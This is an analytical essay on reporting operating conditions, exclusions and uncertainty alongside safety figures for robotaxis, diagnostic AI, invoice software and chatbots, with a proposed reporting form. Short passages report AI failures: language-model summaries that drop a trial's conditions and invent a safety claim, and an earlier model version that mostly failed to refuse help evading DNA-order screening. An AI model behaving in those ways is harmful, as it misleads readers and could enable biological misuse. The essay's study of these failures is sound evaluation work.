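People can see a written limit and ignore it, just as they can with a permission prompt. In 2022, IIHS surveyed about 600 owners who routinely used one of three driver-assistance systems, roughly 200 per system. None of the systems can replace a driver, but *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

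With about 200 people per system, chance could move each of the first two figures by about 7 percentage points, so the gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot may be small. Both clearly differ from ProPILOT Assist. IIHS suspects that design and marketing contributed. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name "Autopilot" suggests an airliner. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* also singles out "Autopilot" as a name that suggests drivers can look away from the road, based on an earlier survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five system names. But the owners of the three systems differed in age and sex, and Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, so the 2022 survey can't isolate the effect of a name.

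It also can't distinguish drivers who didn't know the limits from drivers who knew and ignored them, and clearer wording would help only the first group. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which both systems do as a last step when a driver doesn't respond to warnings. Some had confused this lockout with an ordinary pause, but the figure still suggests that many drivers had received warnings and not acted on them.

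These drivers formed their views partly from experience with their own cars, so the survey is weak evidence about how people read a percentage in a press release or a system card.

### What language models leave out of summaries

Many people now read a chatbot's summary instead of the original document, and conditions can disappear there too. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries that ten language models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

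In one example, a trial concluded that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that was not in the trial's conclusion.

The table shows how often summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves did.

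| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also told the model to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to overgeneralize. None of the three Claude models in the study differed significantly from the original abstracts. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

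Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with medical experts who had summarized the same 100 full-length articles for a journal's news service. The models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. If 25% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, for example, this odds ratio would mean that about 62% of the models' summaries did, which is about two and a half times the experts' share rather than nearly five times.

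None of the 4,900 summaries covered a system card. A system card is much longer than an abstract and can state a condition many pages from the result, so a summary might leave out even more. But a reader who asks a chatbot about one limit may get a good answer. Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as correct without judging whether its conclusions were justified. Some of the changes they counted were minor, such as "was common" becoming "is common".

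All ten models have since had successors, which may distort less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no distortions or invented facts from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers each to questions about cancer research papers. By the rule of three, this is compatible with a distortion rate of up to 4%. The models did leave things out, Gemini 2.5 Pro most of all, so an accurate answer can still lack the condition that a safety figure depends on. Asking a second model would often not recover that condition, because the models tended to leave out the same things.

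A sentence such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" leaves readers to decide how many patients it covers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. "Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers" has the same form.

### What existing rules ask for

Several guidelines and laws try to keep conditions attached to results, but few of them make anyone count the cases left out.

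#### The RAVE checklist for driverless cars

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for studies that compare the crash rates of driverless cars with a benchmark. Researchers from universities, insurers and vehicle companies wrote it, and four of the 15 authors worked at Waymo. Each item is labelled "required" or "recommended", but the checklist has no legal force, and even a required item applies only if the data allow.

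Scanlon and colleagues require researchers to give the driving locations, including road types, disclose whether a human supervisor was present, and discuss the limits of the study's scope. They only recommend naming the automated driving system (ADS) and explaining why the study leaves out particular outcomes. They also want narrower research questions. They consider "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" too broad, and prefer to ask whether cars without a human supervisor have fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area.

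Waymo's fleet drove a few freeway miles, and its 82% figure may rely on a human benchmark with a different share of them. The checklist covers this problem. Researchers can weight the human crash rate to match the fleet's mix of roads, or compare each type of road separately. Either method would resolve the doubt about Waymo's freeway miles, but Scanlon and colleagues only recommend adjusting for such differences.

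No item requires researchers to report how many crashes or miles they excluded. They must describe their method well enough for someone with the same data to repeat it, so an outsider could often reconstruct the count. The IIHS researchers published their counts, which started at 1,692 federal records and ended at 159 crashes.

#### STARD-AI for diagnostic studies

Under a stricter rule in medicine, studies of diagnostic AI should report the test's intended use and how it fits into clinical work. This is a revised item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah et al., 2025) builds on STARD 2015, which covers diagnostic studies in general. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol that maps a study onto STARD-AI, the new guideline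 has 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revised.

STARD 2015 asks researchers to show the flow of participants in a diagram and explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results. The template diagram starts with everyone who might have been eligible and gives the number who dropped out at each stage, with reasons. With those numbers, a reader can recalculate a sensitivity to account for such results, including those of the 33 people whose photographs IDx-DR could not read.

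The diagram shows how many people the researchers excluded, but not how accurate the test would have been for them. It also covers only people they considered for the study, so a clinic still has to work out what share of its own patients would have qualified.

#### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act makes some disclosure a legal duty for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what the provider must tell organizations that use such a system. The instructions for use must include

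- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect;
- any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that could affect that accuracy;
- risks from foreseeable misuse;
- performance for specific groups of people, "when appropriate".

The European Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the instructions must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. Neither article requires a count of excluded cases, the share of real use that falls inside the envelope, or a benchmark rate.

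These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in listed fields now start on December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives employment, education and biometrics as examples of the listed fields. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

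Medical devices are among the regulated products. Road vehicles come under separate approval rules, and a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The two articles would therefore not normally cover a robotaxi's crash rate or a chatbot's refusal rate. They also concern instructions for the organization that uses a system, so a press release can still give a percentage without the conditions behind it.

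#### American guidance on medical devices

The FDA's 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests advises against discarding equivocal results when calculating accuracy. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommended that labels describe a device's performance and known limitations, and it included a sample model card. FDA guidance is not binding, so makers can take another approach that meets the legal requirements.

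| Rule | Binding? | Conditions it covers | Does it ask for a count of excluded cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVE | No | Locations, road types, human supervision, limits of scope | No |
| STARD-AI, with STARD 2015 | No | Intended use, eligibility, clinical setting | Yes, for people considered for the study |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Intended purpose, tested accuracy, circumstances that affect it | No |
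| FDA guidance | No | Performance and known limitations | Partly, since equivocal results should stay in the calculation |

### Safety cases and envelope claims

Disclosure rules specify what a developer should report, while a safety case also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims into types. The table shows four types, with their examples shortened. The last column adds the evidence each would need.

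| Type of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for summarizing documents in approved workplaces | Tests across everything the purpose covers |
| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as the previous version | The same tests on both versions, and a reason to accept the old one |
| Constrained | The system is safe with text from internal sources, when authorized employees use it | Tests in those conditions, and proof that something enforces them |
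| Envelope-constrained | The system is safe inside a validated envelope, and moves to a safe state when it detects that it has left | Tests inside the envelope, tests of exit detection, and tests of the safe state |

An envelope-constrained claim covers more than a constrained one. If a company claims only that its car is safe in dry weather, the claim does not cover rain. If it adds that the car will stop safely when rain starts, it is also making a claim about what happens outside the envelope. A perfect record in dry weather is no evidence for this added claim.

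Detection and response need separate tests because either can fail without the other. Waymo's software did not detect the closed ramps in Phoenix. At the flooded road, it detected the water but drove on, so it would have passed a test of detection alone.

The invoice system from earlier fails on 1 in 100 handwritten invoices, which make up 2% of the total. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the handwritten invoices and the handover to a clerk works for 95% of those, so 76% reach the clerk. Leaving aside the clerk's own mistakes, the other 24% would add 0.48 failures per 10,000 invoices to the 0.98 from printed ones. Tests on printed invoices could support only the 0.98 figure.

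Evidence of this kind is rare in the research on safety cases. Lee and colleagues found that no more than 10% of the 112 studies they reviewed linked their claims to monitoring and governance after deployment. They classified 26 studies as explicitly making constrained claims, a category that includes claims limited to an operating envelope. Only eight of those studies also explicitly use data from real operation. The classification involves judgment, and the review covers only papers they had collected by August 2025.

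They also found that marginal claims often rest on a system being "no worse than" a baseline, without defining how safe the baseline is. A safety case can therefore have the right structure and still lack the information a reader needs to judge it.

Sometimes a developer can avoid relying on detection. Lee and colleagues describe capability-limited claims, for example that a system can run only approved tools in an isolated environment. If ordinary code enforces the limit, the developer has to show that the code works, not that the model detects when it has exceeded the limit. This approach would suit Replit's code freeze, but it can't prevent a robotaxi from encountering a closed lane.

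### A short reporting form

The nine lines below would fit on half a page next to a published result. The right-hand column shows them filled in for the invoice system, using an invented test record.

| Line | What to write | Invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One measured result, as failures per unit of use | 1 failure per 10,000 invoices |
| Envelope | The conditions of the measurement | Printed invoices |
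| Share of real use inside | The share of ordinary cases that meet those conditions | 98% over all customers; 70% for a builders' merchant |
| Exclusions, and when decided | What the developer left out, how many cases, and whether it decided before seeing results | Handwritten invoices, excluded before testing |
| Benchmark rate | The failure rate of the alternative in the same conditions | A clerk fails on 1 in 1,000 |
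| Uncertainty | The amount of evidence and a range | 10 failures in 100,000 tests; 95% interval 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000 |
| Performance outside | A measured rate, or "unknown" | 1 failure per 100 |
| Exit detection | What detects exits, how often it misses, and what happens next | A detector catches 80% and sends them to a clerk |
| Version and expiry | The version, and the date or changes that end the claim | Version 2.0; six months, or any change of model |

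The first line is for failures per unit of use because use per failure can mislead. Scanlon and colleagues give the example of one car that drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another that drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both drive 250,000 more miles per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer. Tesla's quarterly figures are in miles per crash.

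The third line matters most to a buyer, and none of the rules above clearly requires it. A developer can estimate the share from its logs, but that average may not fit every customer, as the builders' merchant example shows. A buyer can get a better estimate by checking a few hundred of its own recent cases against the envelope.

The expiry line needs more than a date. Lee and colleagues point out that many products depend on another company's language model, which that company can change without notice. The product's developer may then be quoting a test result for a system that no longer exists.

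### Three claims rewritten

A form is too long for a headline or an advertisement, so each of these three-sentence versions keeps only the lines that would most change a reader's conclusion. The first replaces Waymo's statement that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

> Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. They had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than an estimate for human drivers on surface streets in those areas. Without the two largest adjustments to that estimate, the difference is about 66%. These figures combine every software version and do not measure how safe the cars are on freeways or in snow. In 2026 the cars sometimes failed to recognize closed freeway lanes, so they can't be assumed to detect every condition outside the tested ones.

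This does not give the share of real use, because Waymo does not publish how many of its miles are on freeways. It also omits the statistical uncertainty, which is small here. With about 180 crashes, chance alone would put the reduction between roughly 80% and 85% if the benchmark were exact. The space is better used for the adjustments to the benchmark, which matter far more.

The second claim is that IDx-DR has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%.

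In a 2018 trial at ten American primary care clinics, the IDx-DR software flagged 173 of 198 adults with more than mild diabetic retinopathy (87%, 95% confidence interval about 82% to 91%) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (90%). These figures leave out 81 of the 900 people enrolled, including 33 whose photographs the software could not read. Clinics must refer patients with unreadable photographs to a specialist. The results apply to the software version and camera used in the trial, and the trial did not test people with known retinopathy or persistent vision loss.

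The software can detect on its own when a photograph is unreadable, which is one way a case can fall outside the operating envelope. A clear photograph doesn't show whether a doctor has already diagnosed the patient, so clinic staff have to ask. The share of real use that falls within the envelope depends on the clinic, which could count how many of its patients with diabetes meet the indication.

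The third claim is that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 100% of dangerous requests in a biology test.

Before its release in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in SecureBio's test of whether an agent would help evade DNA-order screening, whether the separate biology classifiers were on or off. An earlier version had refused only 2.1% of requests with the classifiers off, so the result applies only to the version tested. It does not show how the model responds to requests that an attacker has repeatedly reworded, and it would rule out a failure rate above 3% only if the test had at least 100 independent requests.

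The benchmark line would help here too, because the updated version only matched earlier OpenAI models on this test.

### Will anybody read the conditions?

One objection is that each rewritten claim is several times longer than the one it replaces, and people skip long qualifiers. The IIHS survey supports this objection, since many drivers treated their cars as self-driving despite widespread warnings.

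Writers can make the most important condition harder to lose by putting it in the same phrase as the number. In "82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets", the road type adds only three words, and anyone quoting the phrase would have to delete them to lose the condition. A language model may still do so, as Llama 3.3 did with the conditions in the dulaglutide trial's conclusion.

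To choose the condition, a developer can multiply each excluded group's share of real use by its failure rate. Handwritten invoices make up 2% of use and fail 1% of the time, so they contribute 2 failures per 10,000 invoices. An excluded currency that made up 0.1% of invoices and failed at the same rate would contribute only 0.1 failures per 10,000, so the developer can leave it for the full form.

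Researchers could test whether this works by randomly giving readers the bare percentage, the percentage with one condition, or the three-sentence version, then asking whether the result covers a case outside the envelope, such as a freeway. If 40% of readers of the bare percentage answered correctly, about 170 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. Researchers could also ask language models to summarize each of the same texts in one sentence.

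When people ignore a limit they know about, better wording will not help. The system should enforce the limit where it can. Drivers may accept this more readily than companies fear. In the IIHS survey, just over half of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had been locked out found it irritating, but once somebody explained the purpose of lockouts, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

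### When nobody knows what happens outside

Developers often have no failure rate for cases outside the envelope because they usually haven't tested them. They should write "unknown" instead of leaving the line out, so that a reader can calculate how much the gap could matter. If nobody had tested the invoice system on handwriting, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.98 per 10,000, if it never failed on handwritten invoices, to about 201 per 10,000, if it always did.

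That range is too wide to use, but a small test would narrow it greatly. Suppose the developer tests the system on 300 handwritten invoices and it fails on three. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate for handwriting is then about 2.6%, and the overall rate is at most about 6 per 10,000. Testing another 300 printed invoices would add almost no information, because 100,000 have already been tested.

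This method works only for exclusions that somebody has thought of. Nobody can sample conditions that are missing from every list, so the form will always understate what is unknown. The developer can at least report how many incidents it could not match to any condition it had tested.

### Does disclosure reward companies that test less?

Honest reporting can put a careful company at a disadvantage. If one supplier tests its invoice software on handwritten invoices and reports 1 failure in 100, while a competitor skips the test and writes "unknown", the first product may look worse even though its buyers know more about how it performs.

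Similarly, the robotaxi companies Cruise and Zoox published too little mileage data to be included in the IIHS comparison, so neither had to explain a mixed result like Waymo's in San Francisco.

A buyer can reduce this advantage by treating "unknown" as a bad result. Using the upper bounds above, the tested invoice system fails at most about 6 times in 10,000 and the untested one up to 201 times, so the supplier that tested gets a much better rating. Almost any product would look unusable if the buyer applied this rule to every conceivable condition, so it is more practical to apply it only to conditions that occur in the buyer's own work and ask the supplier to test those.

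Testing also reveals weaknesses that a company can then fix, a benefit that a comparison of disclosures doesn't capture. For example, OpenAI repaired the model with the 2.1% refusal rate after SecureBio's test revealed the weakness.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act can help because it covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones. A provider that sells a high-risk system in Finland could hardly justify leaving out Finnish by saying it had never tested the system in that language. But the article does not require an accuracy figure for each circumstance, so a provider might comply by naming Finnish and still not running the test.
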